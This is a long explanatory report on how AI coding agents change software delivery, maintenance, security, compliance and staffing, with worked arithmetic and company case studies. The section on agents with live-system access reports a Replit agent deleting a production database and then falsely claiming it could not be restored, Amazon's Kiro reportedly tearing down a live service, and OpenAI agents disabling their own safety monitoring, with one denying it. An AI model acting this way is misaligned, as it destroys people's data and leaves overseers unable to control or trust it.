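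Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, was more positive on 29 November. In an interview, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, by which he meant that AI helps scientists design, train and debug its successors (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Google had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. Faisal notes in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (2026) that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the process runs by itself.

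Google's way of working can hardly have changed much in six weeks, and the November models must have been well under way in October. Both accounts could be right if research gets harder as the easy improvements run out, because AI might then do much of the work just to keep progress steady. The accounts also came on different occasions, one in a safety report, where a finding of rapid acceleration would have counted as a risk, and the other in an interview after a successful run of launches.

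Anthropic's results look different. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal performance data, staffing figures and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the assessment as finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the conclusion properly.

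A doubling is large, but much smaller than the gains Anthropic and its staff report. According to PulseAugur's *Anthropic AI writes 80% of code, DeepMind accelerates science*, Anthropic says its engineers' output per quarter had grown eightfold by May 2026. If that figure counts merged code, it measures the stage that AI speeds up most. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) cites informal reports from Anthropic staff of a twelvefold speed-up.

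Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, explains how people could be ten times as fast while progress only doubles. Models improve because companies use more computing power to train them and because researchers find better methods. If training power keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding a better method takes researchers' work, *H*, and computing power for experiments, *E*. If the two matter equally, the pace of discovery is proportional to

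$$\sqrt{H \times E}$$

If *E* stays the same, doubling the pace takes four times as much work and tripling it takes nine times as much. Each new idea is also harder to find than the last, so Cotra estimates a figure of roughly ten.

The match with the staff's twelvefold estimate is weaker evidence than it looks, because the answer depends on assuming equal weights. If researchers' work counted for only a third, they would need to be 8 to 27 times as fast, even without allowing for ideas getting harder to find. But something similar applies to any team whose results depend on more than its own labour. The invoicing company needs customers' answers and a month-end invoice run, just as a laboratory needs experiments, and faster engineers do not get it more of either.

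### Ordinary companies

Evidence from outside the AI companies consists mostly of surveys and log data. DORA, a research group at Google, surveys software developers every year about their teams' throughput (roughly how quickly and how often they release changes) and instability (how often those releases fail and need repair). In 2024 it found that teams using more AI had lower throughput. DORA (2025) found that throughput was higher where people used more AI, but instability was still higher too. TechTarget's *Google DORA* describes the change as delivery catching up with the coding tools. RedMonk (2025) reports that heavier users of AI also described themselves as more effective and their organisations as performing better, while friction and burnout were no different.

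These are associations in people's answers, and a well-run company may both adopt AI sooner and release more often. Faros AI, which sells software for analysing engineering data, looked at logs instead. In its *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025*, developers using AI completed 21% more tasks and merged 98% more pull requests, but company-wide delivery stayed flat. Each completed task took about 64% more pull requests, which may be because developers split their work into smaller pieces or were correcting earlier changes. Reviews also took 91% longer, according to Faros AI's original report of July 2025.

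*The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026) cites more alarming figures from DORA's 2026 report on the return on investment in AI. Monthly incidents rose by nearly 60%, and incidents per pull request rose by 242%. These figures can't both describe the same teams, because the number of pull requests would have had to fall by more than half, yet the report associates AI with more code-related tasks per team. They may come from different groups of companies. The estimate that the share of failed changes rises from 5% to 6% is easier to use. At those rates, a team that went from 20 changes a month to 40 would go from one failure a month to 2.4.

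The 2025 figures predate the models that made agents widely useful. Charity Majors, a software executive with a background in reliability engineering, dates the turning point to November 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. She writes in *AI demands more engineering discipline. Not less* (2026) that AI has since written code about as good as the median engineer's, at least for common kinds of work. Throughput gains are presumably larger now, and so is the backlog of changes waiting for review.

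### Where the delay goes

Suppose the euro invoice took the team fifteen working days: four to agree on what the customer wanted, five to write the code, and two each for review, testing and release. Now an agent writes the code in half a day. The change takes ten and a half days, so coding became ten times as fast and delivery 1.4 times. Engineers call the general rule Amdahl's law. If a share *p* of the time becomes *k* times as fast, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

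$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/k}$$

Here *p* is a third, so even instant coding could make delivery at most 1.5 times as fast. Huxiu uses the same law to argue that an explosion in AI's abilities is not imminent.

The law covers one change from start to finish. A team has many changes under way at once, and the number it can deliver in a month depends on the stage with the least capacity. Before AI, that was often coding. Once agents do the coding, changes arrive faster at the next stage, where a colleague has to read them.

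Reviews slow down before reviewers reach full capacity. Say the team's reviewers can handle ten changes a week on average and take them in order. If changes arrive at random and some take much longer to review than others, the average change spends 1/(10 − n) weeks in review, where n is the average number of changes that arrive each week.

| Changes arriving per week | Average time in review |
|---|---|
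| 5 | 1 working day |
| 8 | 2.5 working days |
| 9 | 5 working days |
| 9.5 | 10 working days |
| 12 | The backlog grows by two changes every week |

A team that goes from eight changes a week to nine and a half has written 19% more code, but each change now waits four times as long for review. AI can also reduce how many changes reviewers can handle, because the changes tend to be bigger and the engineer who submits one may not be able to explain code she didn't write.

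Teams respond by approving changes that nobody has read closely, putting more people on review, or handing review to AI as well. Majors argues that automatic checking is improving very quickly, and that after the surprise of 2025 it is harder to excuse people who will believe in it only when they see it, though she doesn't tell companies to stop reviewing code now. The evidence so far is mixed. Gergely reports that Anthropic and Linear, which makes project-tracking software, have been letting agents fix bugs and clear up technical debt on their own initiative. The results are better than most people would recently have expected, but a person still has to review the code before merging it.

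If AI took over most of the review, the queue would move to testing. A company can buy more machines to run automated tests, but each merged change may break the changes still waiting, so the team must test those again. An agent that has misunderstood the request will also write tests that confirm its mistake. So someone who knows that French customers expect the euro figure at the bottom of the page has to check the printed invoices, and one person can check only so many in a day.

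Next, the team has to wait for decisions. A product manager who used to settle the details of two features a week is now asked to settle five. AI helps here, because an agent can build both versions of the invoice by the afternoon, and customers find it easier to choose between two real pages than to describe what they want. But they may still take days to answer. Even in AI research, people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue, according to the *Technical primer* from the UK government's AI Security Institute.

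Release is the hardest stage to speed up, because part of it is waiting to see what happens. If the team first gives the new invoice to fifty customers who all send their invoices at the end of the month, it won't know whether the rounding is right until then. A company that releases every Friday also puts more changes into each release. If one change in fifty breaks something, a release with five changes goes wrong about 10% of the time and one with twenty changes about a third of the time, and the engineers then have twenty changes to check instead of five. Releasing smaller batches more often solves most of that problem, but a company has to invest in the systems to do it.

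### Teams of three to five

Much of this delay is people waiting for each other, and a very small team avoids some of it. A team of fifteen has 105 pairs of people who might need to agree on something, while a team of four has six. AI-native companies, which organise themselves around AI from the start, therefore favour teams of three to five engineers who direct agents.

Gergely describes a Meta planning slide, obtained by Reuters, on which teams of that size do the work of ten to twenty people. Meta's executives had admired startups in Asia that worked this way, and the company tried such "pods" in February 2026 but abandoned the larger plan in May. Gergely also mentions a fully remote HR software startup with 70 engineers that goes further. It puts one engineer in charge of each project and says the approach works well.

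Neither the slide nor the startup's verdict measures what such teams deliver, but the formula by which four engineers could do the work of ten can be used to estimate how much AI would have to do for them to deliver more. For the four to do the work of fifteen, AI would need to take over 83% of the work instead of 70%, if checking took the same share of the old working time. If the smaller team also saved another tenth of the old working time on meetings and messages, 73% would be enough. Those shares are high but not absurd for a new product.

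A new product suits a small team. Its engineers made the design decisions themselves, so they know the reasons for them. They can change the database without asking permission, and a failure affects a few hundred customers who expect problems with a new product. Gergely accepts that engineering teams at startups are becoming a lot smaller, but points out that those companies stayed small as they grew and never had to do without people who had built the product.

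In a large old system, different people know different parts. Suppose two members of a team of fifteen know each part of the program, and the company keeps four people chosen at random. The chance that both people who know a given part have left is 11/15 × 10/14, or 52%, so about half of the program would have nobody left who understood it. A company that knew who understood what could choose more carefully. Changes to an old system also often need approval from other teams, and shrinking one team doesn't make the others any faster. The migration in The Decoder's article is an exception. Google's engineers and agents completed a complex move of existing code six times faster than a year earlier, probably because the old version shows what the new one must do.

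METR's second trial does not support the idea that AI helps more with new software. The newly recruited developers worked partly on smaller and younger projects, and AI saved them 4% of their time, compared with 18% for the original group. The confidence intervals overlap so much that the difference may be due to chance. The trial also timed single tasks, so it could not detect any time saved by having fewer people to consult.

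So a few people with AI can plausibly match a much larger team when the product is new, the people who built it still work on it, machines can check most of the work, and failures are easy to undo. Payroll software for a thousand companies doesn't meet most of these conditions, even if the same four engineers could write all of its code in a month.

Small teams also lose cover for absence. If each engineer is away on 15% of working days, for holidays, illness or training, a team of three has at most one person at work on about 15 days a year, leaving no colleague to review an urgent change. For a team of five, this happens less than one day a year. A project with a single engineer has nobody who knows it on about 37 days a year. The real figures will be worse wherever everyone wants the same weeks off in August. A normal on-call rota for nights and weekends needs six or more people, so small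 teams have to share one. The HR startup can do that with its 70 engineers, but a four-person company cannot.

Gergely adds that a team of five or fewer has almost no spare time to try things out or help another team. Its junior members also get feedback from fewer people and learn judgement from fewer experienced colleagues. A company won't notice these problems in the first year.

People disagree about how much shared knowledge matters. According to Majors, many good engineers hold a view much like Naur's, that a team's real product is its shared understanding of the software. On that view, a one-person project would be a contradiction in terms. Majors sees the appeal, but thinks memory is a poor place to keep some of that understanding, because people forget, get distracted and picture the system differently from how users experience it. A small team that monitors its running software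 closely and records the reasons for its decisions could therefore lose less knowledge than a large team that relies on memory.

The HR startup won't see one drawback of this arrangement until people leave. If it has 70 projects and a tenth of its engineers resign each year, seven projects a year will pass to people who have never worked on them and who will need time before they can safely change anything.

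## What happens to maintenance, security and compliance when AI does the coding?

Somebody has to maintain every line of code for as long as customers use it, and AI agents have made it much easier to add code. Whether the maintenance burden grows depends on how much AI also helps with that work, and on which checks teams drop to cope with the extra code.

### How the upkeep grows

Suppose the invoicing program has 100,000 lines of code and every thousand lines need three hours of upkeep a month. The original six engineers together work about 900 hours a month, so upkeep takes a third of their time. They add 2,000 lines a month without AI and 8,000 with agents.

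| After two years | Lines of code | Upkeep per month | Share of the team's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 148,000 | 444 hours | 49% |
| AI writes code, people maintain it | 292,000 | 876 hours | 97% |
| AI writes code and halves the upkeep per line | 292,000 | 438 hours | 49% |

A real team would stop adding features long before upkeep took 97% of its time. Upkeep also varies across real code, since engineers may not touch some files for years. Still, by this arithmetic, if AI doubles the size of a program, it has to halve the upkeep per line to keep total maintenance work at what it would have been without AI.

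Cutting staff while the codebase grows makes the code harder for the remaining engineers to understand. If a team shrinks from six engineers to four while its code grows from 100,000 lines to 292,000, each engineer's share rises from about 17,000 lines to 73,000, and they wrote few of those lines themselves.

The checks that delay a release are the easiest to drop. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, a May 2026 study, covers 364 merged pull requests written by AI agents. In 288 of them (79%), there was no visible feedback or correction from a reviewer, though someone may have read the code carefully and had nothing to add. Reviewers left visible feedback or corrections on 29 of 49 merged pull requests by GitHub Copilot, but on only one of 167 by OpenAI's Codex.

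Some faults take months to show. A rounding error may affect only the annual summary, and a password that the new code relies on may expire after a year. Suppose one change in twenty contains a hidden fault, and each hidden fault has a one in six chance of causing a failure in any given month. A team that releases 20 changes a month will see about one such failure a month. If agents let it release 80 changes of the same quality, it will eventually see four a month, but only about 2.3 in the third month. Failures per change will seem to have fallen by more than 40%, so a manager who judges the experiment after one quarter may well wrongly conclude that agents write safer code than engineers.

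### What happens to AI-written code in real projects

Public software projects keep a record of every change, so researchers can follow what happens to AI-written code after a project accepts it. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared projects before and after they adopted the coding tool Cursor. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) followed individual lines of code to see which ones later needed fixing. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) counted how often projects undid whole changes. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) used checking programs to find known kinds of fault in AI-written commits (recorded changes). Because such studies disagree, *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) tested how much of the disagreement comes from how researchers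 measure.

| Study | AI-written code | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | 806 projects that adopted Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025 | 1,380 similar projects that did not |
| Xia and Miller | Lines that agents added to 182 projects, May 2025 to May 2026 | Lines that people added to the same projects |
| Kraishan | 33,596 pull requests by five agents, December 2024 to July 2025 | 4,027 pull requests by people |
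| Liu and colleagues | 302,600 commits in 6,299 projects, up to March 2026 | Nothing |
| Rahman and colleagues | Agents' share of 854,139 lines in 215 projects | People's share of the same lines |

The clearest sign of growing technical debt comes from the Cursor study by He and colleagues. Projects added three to five times as many lines as expected in the first month of using Cursor, but the gain had disappeared after two months. Warnings from a program that looks for likely faults rose by 30%, and complexity, a score for how hard the code is to follow, rose by 42%. Both stayed up. Duplicated code rose by 7%, which could be chance. The study also estimated how the measures affect one another over time and found that, as people fear, extra warnings and complexity slowed later work. However, half of these projects had three contributors or fewer, and they used tools that are now about two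 years old.

Xia and Miller found that later changes replaced agents' lines and people's lines at about the same rate, but corrections replaced agents' lines at a 49% higher rate (confidence interval 5% to 112%). Few lines of either kind needed repair. Six months after release, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of the agents' lines and 2.7% of the people's. The maintenance burden varied greatly between projects. It tended to be higher where more changes went in without review, but all the project characteristics Xia and Miller tested together explained only 6% of the variation.

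Kraishan's results are more favourable to AI. Within 90 days, projects had undone 11.5% of the changes people made, 6.1% of Codex's and 14.5% of those by Devin, Cognition's agent. The other three agents were close to the human rate. Kraishan concludes that the feared debt had not materialised on these measures. One weakness is that at least 8,000 of the 17,756 Codex changes came from projects outside the 810 that supplied the human sample, and some projects undo changes far more readily than others. People may also have given Codex easier tasks.

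Rahman and colleagues ran 88 analyses of the same lines, each with slightly different but defensible choices. Code from agents that a developer supervises, mostly Copilot, lasted longer than human code in nearly all of them. For Devin, which works more independently, the result depended on those choices. When they treated every line as separate evidence, 15 of 22 comparisons across projects showed its code needing changes sooner. But one commit can replace hundreds of lines at once, and when they allowed for that, only three did. They also found that Xia and Miller's result on corrections depends on how a researcher decides which commits are bug fixes, so the 49% is uncertain. Under every choice, people made most of the later changes to agents' code.

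AI also repairs existing code. Liu and colleagues found that AI commits introduced 432,748 minor flaws, such as unused variables, and removed 439,817. But AI introduced about 1.5 times as many security problems as it fixed. Of all the problems it introduced, 22.7% were still there when the researchers checked. The study had no human comparison group, so it is unclear whether that share is high, and a manual check suggested that about one in seven of the flagged problems was a false alarm.

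*Echoes of AI* (2025) reports a randomised trial with 151 participants, nearly all professionals. In the first stage, some added a feature to a program with AI and others without it. In the second, new developers changed the resulting code without AI. The trial found no reliable evidence that AI-assisted code was harder or easier to change. But a person supervised every line, and the program was small enough for a newcomer to learn in an afternoon, so the result is more reassuring about developers using AI than about AI working alone.

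### Security flaws that spread

The two studies comparing the security of agents' and people's code seem to contradict each other. Xia and Miller found 1.51 times as many serious security warnings per line in agents' code as in people's. In Kraishan's sample, 2.9% of agents' pull requests contained at least one suspicious pattern, against 4.6% of people's. The studies used different checking programs, and Kraishan's data end in July 2025, when people were still using agents mainly for small jobs. Claude Code was the exception in that sample, with suspicious patterns in 9.5% of its changes, but its typical change was more than nine times as long as a person's.

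In *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Rabbi and Turzo (2026) examined 675 security-related changes written by AI agents and found that the same few weaknesses recurred. One of them, path traversal, lets an outsider open files outside the folder a program is supposed to share. In the invoicing program, it could let one customer read another's invoices.

Agents also copy flaws from the code around them. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) took real programs, removed a piece of code at the site of a known flaw and had agents rewrite it from a short description. Each of the 20 tasks came in two versions. In one, similar code elsewhere in the program included the necessary safety check, and in the other it didn't. The share of secure solutions was on average 35 percentage points lower in the second version.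 The models tested included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. In a separate set of 96 tasks, agents had to write a new web application next to finished ones that they did not need. Insecure code in the neighbouring applications made a much smaller difference there, about 3 points.

When Sun and colleagues asked the agents to review their own flawed code, the agents identified the flaw in about 70% of cases. Asked to explain the choice, they pointed to similar code elsewhere in 76.5% of cases. Warning them in advance reduced the copying but did not stop it. Secure examples also made new code safer. A company that repairs its old flaws before handing coding to agents will therefore benefit again in many later changes, because the agents will have fewer bad examples to follow.

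Some of these flaws have reached users. Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* lists 78 published vulnerabilities that researchers traced to AI-written code between May 2025 and 24 March 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, the monthly count rose from six in January to 15 in February and at least 35 in March. The rise is hard to interpret because AI was also writing more code each month, and the tracker doesn't count vulnerabilities in human-written code. It also misses cases where the AI tool left no trace in the project's history, so the true number is probably much higher.

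### Agents with access to live systems

In July 2025, an AI agent from Replit, a service that builds and runs software from plain-language requests, deleted Jason Lemkin's live database on the ninth day of his experiment with the service. The deleted records covered more than 1,200 executives and almost 1,200 companies. The agent then reported that he could not restore them, but he tried the restore function and it worked.

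The deletion and the false report need different remedies. Siddiqi argues that the real cause was a single credential that gave access to both the development system and the live one, and that a company that blames the agent will fix nothing. He is right about the deletion. A human engineer at GitLab made the same kind of mistake in 2017, and separate credentials would have kept Replit's agent out of the live system whatever it tried to do. But they would not have prevented the false report, and if Lemkin had believed it, he might have spent days rebuilding data that he could have restored in minutes.

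Amazon had a similar case in December 2025. Cost Explorer, which customers of its cloud business use to track their spending, went down in one region, reportedly for 13 hours (Engadget, *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, 2026). The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, caused the outage. Last Week in AWS, a commentator's site, writes that Kiro tore down and rebuilt part of a live system. Amazon blamed "misconfigured access controls" and called the event user error, not AI. It said the failure affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customer had contacted it about the outage. It also made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

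Amazon added that the same thing could happen with any tool or by hand. That is true of the overly broad permission. It is less convincing for the decision to tear down a running service, if Kiro made that decision, because most engineers with the same permission would have looked for a less drastic fix.

The outages of March 2026 were larger, but by Amazon's account AI played a smaller role. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a Financial Times report of four high-severity incidents on the retail website in one week. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* describes one of them as a six-hour failure that blocked checkout, prices and customer accounts. It also quotes internal documents that linked a "trend of incidents" to "Gen-AI assisted changes". Amazon disputed this, saying that the incidents were unrelated, that only one involved an AI tool and that AI-written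 code caused none of them. In that case, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems then let the mistake spread too far. Amazon also denied reports that it had introduced new approval rules for engineers who use AI.

Amazon has confirmed one AI-related incident in March, and outsiders cannot check whether the internal documents referred to more incidents. The confirmed one shows why it matters to update old documentation, which is dull, hidden work. Somebody should have corrected or deleted the wiki page. An experienced engineer might have known that it was out of date, but the tool used it as if it were current and passed its advice on to a person who trusted it.

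ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) covers OpenAI's October report on two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's internal safety monitoring. One agent then denied having done so. OpenAI thought the cause might be harmless over-persistence but said it had no satisfying explanation. A company can keep its monitoring behind credentials that no agent holds, as Replit could have done with the live database. An engineer investigating a failure should also check an agent's account of its own actions against the system's records.

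### Losing the skill to step in

Lisanne Bainbridge observed in "Ironies of Automation" (1983) that automation leaves people the difficult cases and takes away the practice they need to handle them. Operators learn how a plant behaves by controlling it, and they forget when they only watch. She added that the automated plants of her day relied on operators who had learned the job by hand, and that the next generation would not have that experience. She concluded that the most reliable automatic systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators step in so rarely.

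Engineers on call are in much the same position. Suppose six engineers share the invoicing program's four incidents a month, so each handles eight a year. If AI resolves nine out of ten, each engineer handles less than one a year, and only those the AI could not solve. An InfoQ article (2026) that draws on the incident-training company Uptime Labs calls this the leftover principle. Great Circle (2026) adds that engineers lose current knowledge as well as general skill. An engineer who repaired a service by hand last week will notice when a number looks wrong this week. Reed, in *The Ironies of A^2 I^2*, a talk based partly on real incidents, warns that relying too much on AI can double the time a team takes to recover. These are arguments from experienced practitioners, without controlled comparisons.

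In Shen and Tamkin's trial, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), 52 mostly junior engineers completed tasks with a programming library that was new to them. The half who could use AI did not finish faster by a statistically significant margin, and they scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, against 67% for the others. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. Participants who used the AI mainly to explain things did well, so the result depends on how people use the tool. The trial lasted one session and tested learning, so it cannot show whether experienced engineers forget what they already know.

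Budzyń and colleagues (2025) provide a better test of forgetting, in a study of four Polish clinics that introduced an AI aid for colonoscopies. Experienced doctors found precancerous growths in about 28% of colonoscopies before the aid was introduced, and in about 22% of those they did without it afterwards. The study was not randomised, and something else may have changed over those months. Still, the specialists' detection rate fell within a few months.

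If agents become as reliable at handling incidents as compilers are at producing machine instructions, engineers will no longer need to know how to handle incidents by hand. Hardly any engineer today can write the instructions a compiler produces, and this causes little trouble because compilers almost never need someone to step in. The lost skill matters when agents are good enough that people stop practising but not good enough to work without human help. Bainbridge suggested giving operators regular periods of manual control, or simulators. The software equivalent is a rehearsed failure, in which an engineer restores the service without the agent's help. Each rehearsal takes an afternoon of somebody's time, which a staffing plan will leave out if it counts only tasks AI cannot do.

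### What the rules require of people

The rules that the invoicing company is most likely to face regulate who checks, approves and is responsible for a code change, but none of them stops AI from writing the code.

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) is a contractual standard that card companies impose on businesses handling card data. Version 4.0.1 requires a business to review the software it writes for security flaws before release. The review can be manual or automated, so an AI reviewer may be allowed. If people do the review, it must be done by someone other than the author, and management must approve the change. With either method, every change to a live system needs documented approval by an authorised party, testing, and a procedure for recovering if the change fails. The business must also use access controls to keep test systems separate from live ones.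 Lemkin's arrangement would have broken this rule if he had been handling card data.

The standard assumes that a change has an author. If an engineer instructs an agent, reads its code and approves it, she is arguably both author and reviewer. A cautious company will treat whoever directed the agent as the author and have a colleague approve the change. It will not count a second agent's review as the approval, because it can't hold an agent to account.

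The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires managers of companies with shares listed in the United States to assess their controls over financial reporting every year. At larger companies, the outside auditor must assess them too. Because software produces the figures, auditors check who can change it and who approved each change. Companies usually prevent the author of a change from releasing it alone. The Act does not mention code review, and this separation is the customary way to satisfy an auditor rather than a legal requirement. The American auditing standard accepts that a smaller company with too few people to divide the duties may use other controls. An AI agent may write the accounting code, test the controls and collect the evidence, but it cannot certify the accounts. The chief executive and the finance chief must do that personally, and can go to prison for knowingly certifying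 false ones.

The invoicing company isn't publicly traded, but some of its customers may be. Their auditors will want to know how it prevents anyone from changing an invoice without detection.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements sold in the EU, including installed programs, phone apps and the online services they depend on, but generally not services that people use only through a web browser. If the invoicing program comes with a phone app, its maker has had to report, since 11 September 2026, any flaw that attackers are actively exploiting and any severe security incident. It must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and, for an exploited flaw, a final report within 14 days of a fix being available. If the Act had applied when the Log4j flaw became public, a team that found evidence of an attack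 on its product at 8 p.m. that Thursday would have had to send the early warning by 8 p.m. on Friday and the fuller notice by 8 p.m. on Sunday.

Most of the Act's other duties start on 11 December 2027. Makers will have to supply security updates, normally for at least five years, and keep a list of components. The list needs to cover only the components the product uses directly, so it could name the PDF component but omit the copy of Log4j inside it. Fines can reach 15 million euros or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, although small companies can't be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline.

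These duties fall on the manufacturer, whether a person or an AI wrote the code. An agent may find the flaw, prepare the fix and draft the notice. The Act does not settle when a company "becomes aware" of an attack if its agent detects it on Sunday and nobody reads the alert until Monday. Arguing that nobody knew would be a risky defence for a company that had chosen to leave monitoring entirely to the agent.

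These rules make it hard to sell software that no person is responsible for, and the reporting deadlines mean that somebody has to be reachable at weekends. But the rules do not protect many engineering jobs. Even the card standard lets businesses with few staff combine roles if they add other controls.

### Can AI do the upkeep itself?

Agents are well suited to much maintenance work, such as installing a new version of a component, running the tests and repairing what broke, because the steps have clear results. In the trials at Linear and Anthropic that Gergely reports, the remaining obstacle was human review. Xia and Miller found that agents already made close to half of the bug fixes to agent-written lines. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, agents could often recognise that code they had written was flawed, so a second agent asked only to look for flaws might catch many of them before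 release. That remains to be shown on ordinary code, because Sun and colleagues asked about code that they already knew to be faulty. People would soon ignore a reviewer that also raised ten false alarms a day.

Mathematical proofs could replace some of the human checking. An automated test covers only a few chosen inputs, while a proof covers every input within a stated range. For the euro invoice, a test might confirm that the lines add up to the total on twenty sample invoices, and a proof could show this for every invoice with up to a thousand lines. A small, separate program called a proof checker confirms each step, so nobody has to read the proof or trust the AI that wrote it.

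Formally proving properties of ordinary software used to be far too expensive. People spent about 20 person-years on the proof for seL4, the core of an operating system. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic reports that Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in a project with its partner Theorem. In some cases Claude first found and fixed bugs. This addresses the worry that people cannot read code as fast as agents write it. If agents can also redo the proof after every change, which the low cost makes plausible, a library could stay proven for years without anyone reading its code closely.

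A proof establishes only the property that somebody wrote down. For one library written for a type of computer chip, Claude proved that single-threaded test programs built from it cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. That rules out one of the most dangerous kinds of flaw in those cases, but it doesn't cover larger inputs or show whether the library does what its users want. Somebody still has to decide that the leftover cent belongs on the last line of the invoice before a proof can show that it always goes there. A proof about a library also would not have saved Lemkin's database or corrected Amazon's wiki.

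The invoicing company could reasonably let agents update its components overnight, accept only the updates that pass tests and proof checks, and save its engineers' review time for changes to the rounding rules, access rights and anything that touches customers' records. It should be slower to hand over the backups, because an agent that can restore the live database needs permission to overwrite it.

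## What happened at firms that cut staff and counted on AI?

The experience of seven well-known companies gives a rough idea of how much work AI takes over in practice. None of them kept similar teams at full strength for comparison, and most of the figures come from the executives who made the decisions. Some of the companies later reversed cuts they had made because they expected AI to do the work, either by rehiring people or by restoring the work in other ways.

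| Firm | What it cut | What AI was meant to do | What the firm did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | About 8,000 jobs, May 2026 | Much of the daily work of many teams | Cancelled a second wave, kept the first |
| Block | Over 4,000 jobs, February 2026 | Let a much smaller staff do more | Stands by the cut |
| IgniteTech | Nearly 80% of staff, 2023 to early 2024 | Change how everyone worked | Hired new people, stands by the cut |
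| Ford | Nothing that it attributed to AI | Quality control | Hired, promoted or brought back about 350 engineers |
| Klarna | Outsourced customer service, from 2024 | Answer customers' chats | Began recruiting people again, kept the AI |
| Commonwealth Bank of Australia | 45 call-centre jobs, July 2025 | Answer phone calls | Withdrew the cut within weeks |
| IBM | A couple of hundred HR jobs | Answer employees' questions | Kept the AI, hired in other departments |

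### Meta's plan for much smaller teams

In January 2026, Mark Zuckerberg and his senior managers drew up Project OT (Organization Transformation), a plan for AI agents to do much of the daily work of thousands of employees, with small groups of people supervising them. Katie Paul revealed the plan for Reuters in *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026). She drew on scores of internal documents and recordings and on interviews with more than 20 people, according to The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%*.

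Meta executives explored shrinking many teams by as much as 60% through layoffs, unfilled vacancies and the removal of poor performers. They planned one wave of cuts for May and another for November. On the night of 19 May, hours before the first wave, Zuckerberg called off planning for the second. The next day Meta cut about 8,000 jobs, a tenth of its staff, and that week it moved 7,000 other people into AI roles.

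Meta confirmed the two waves and the 60% figure, but said the figure came from scenarios for certain teams and it never intended to cut 60% of the company. Headlines about Meta replacing 60% of its staff are therefore wrong. Still, one HR executive expected a cut at least as large as the one three years earlier, which was roughly 25%.

According to Meta's internal posts, code changes to its internal platforms and infrastructure rose 220% in a year, new or upgraded features that reached users rose 36%, major technical and security incidents rose 40%, and the time staff spent dealing with them rose 70%. The table sets each measure to 100 a year earlier and shows the ratios.

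| Measure | A year earlier | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Code changes | 100 | 320 |
| Features reaching users | 100 | 136 |
| Major incidents | 100 | 140 |
| Time spent on incidents | 100 | 170 |
| Features per code change | 100 | 43 |
| Incidents per code change | 100 | 44 |
| Incidents per feature | 100 | 103 |
| Time per incident | 100 | 121 |

Each code change produced less than half as much for users as before, which supports critics of the plan, but it also caused less than half as many incidents, which supports the plan's defenders. Neither ratio settles whether the plan worked, because agents may have changed how much code goes into each change. If an engineer used to submit 300 lines at once and an agent submits the same lines in three parts, both ratios fall by two thirds and users notice nothing. The 220% also covers internal platforms, where many changes, such as making a database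 cheaper to run, never become a feature.

Incidents per feature hardly changed, which fits neither side's account. But the total number of incidents rose, and the total is what affects people who use Instagram. How much the extra work matters depends on the share of time engineers used to spend on major incidents, which Meta has not published. An increase from 2% to 3.4% would be a nuisance, while an increase from 20% to 34% would cancel much of what they gained from faster coding.

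A 36% rise in features is better than most measured gains at ordinary companies, but it was far too small for Project OT. If a team shrinks by 60%, each remaining person must deliver 2.5 times as much to keep output the same. A 36% gain supports a cut of about 26%, and only if the extra features are as useful as the old ones and nobody has to deal with extra incidents.

Meta had similar figures when it made the plan. Axios' *Zuck's vision for an AI-powered workforce* (2026) reports that the finance chief, Susan Li, said output per engineer had risen 30% since the start of 2025, and 80% for the heaviest AI users. A team in which every engineer had gained 80% could have shrunk by 44% without producing less. The 60% scenarios therefore relied on agents becoming much better during 2026. Zuckerberg told staff in July that agents had not "accelerated in the way that we expected", though he still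 expected benefits within three to six months.

It is hard to say how much of the trouble came from agents and how much from losing people. Infrastructure teams reported "reliability warning signs" in March, and an April post described agents without enough oversight taking large, disruptive actions that a human would be unlikely to take. Both reports came before the layoffs, so agents probably would have caused some of the incidents even without the layoffs.

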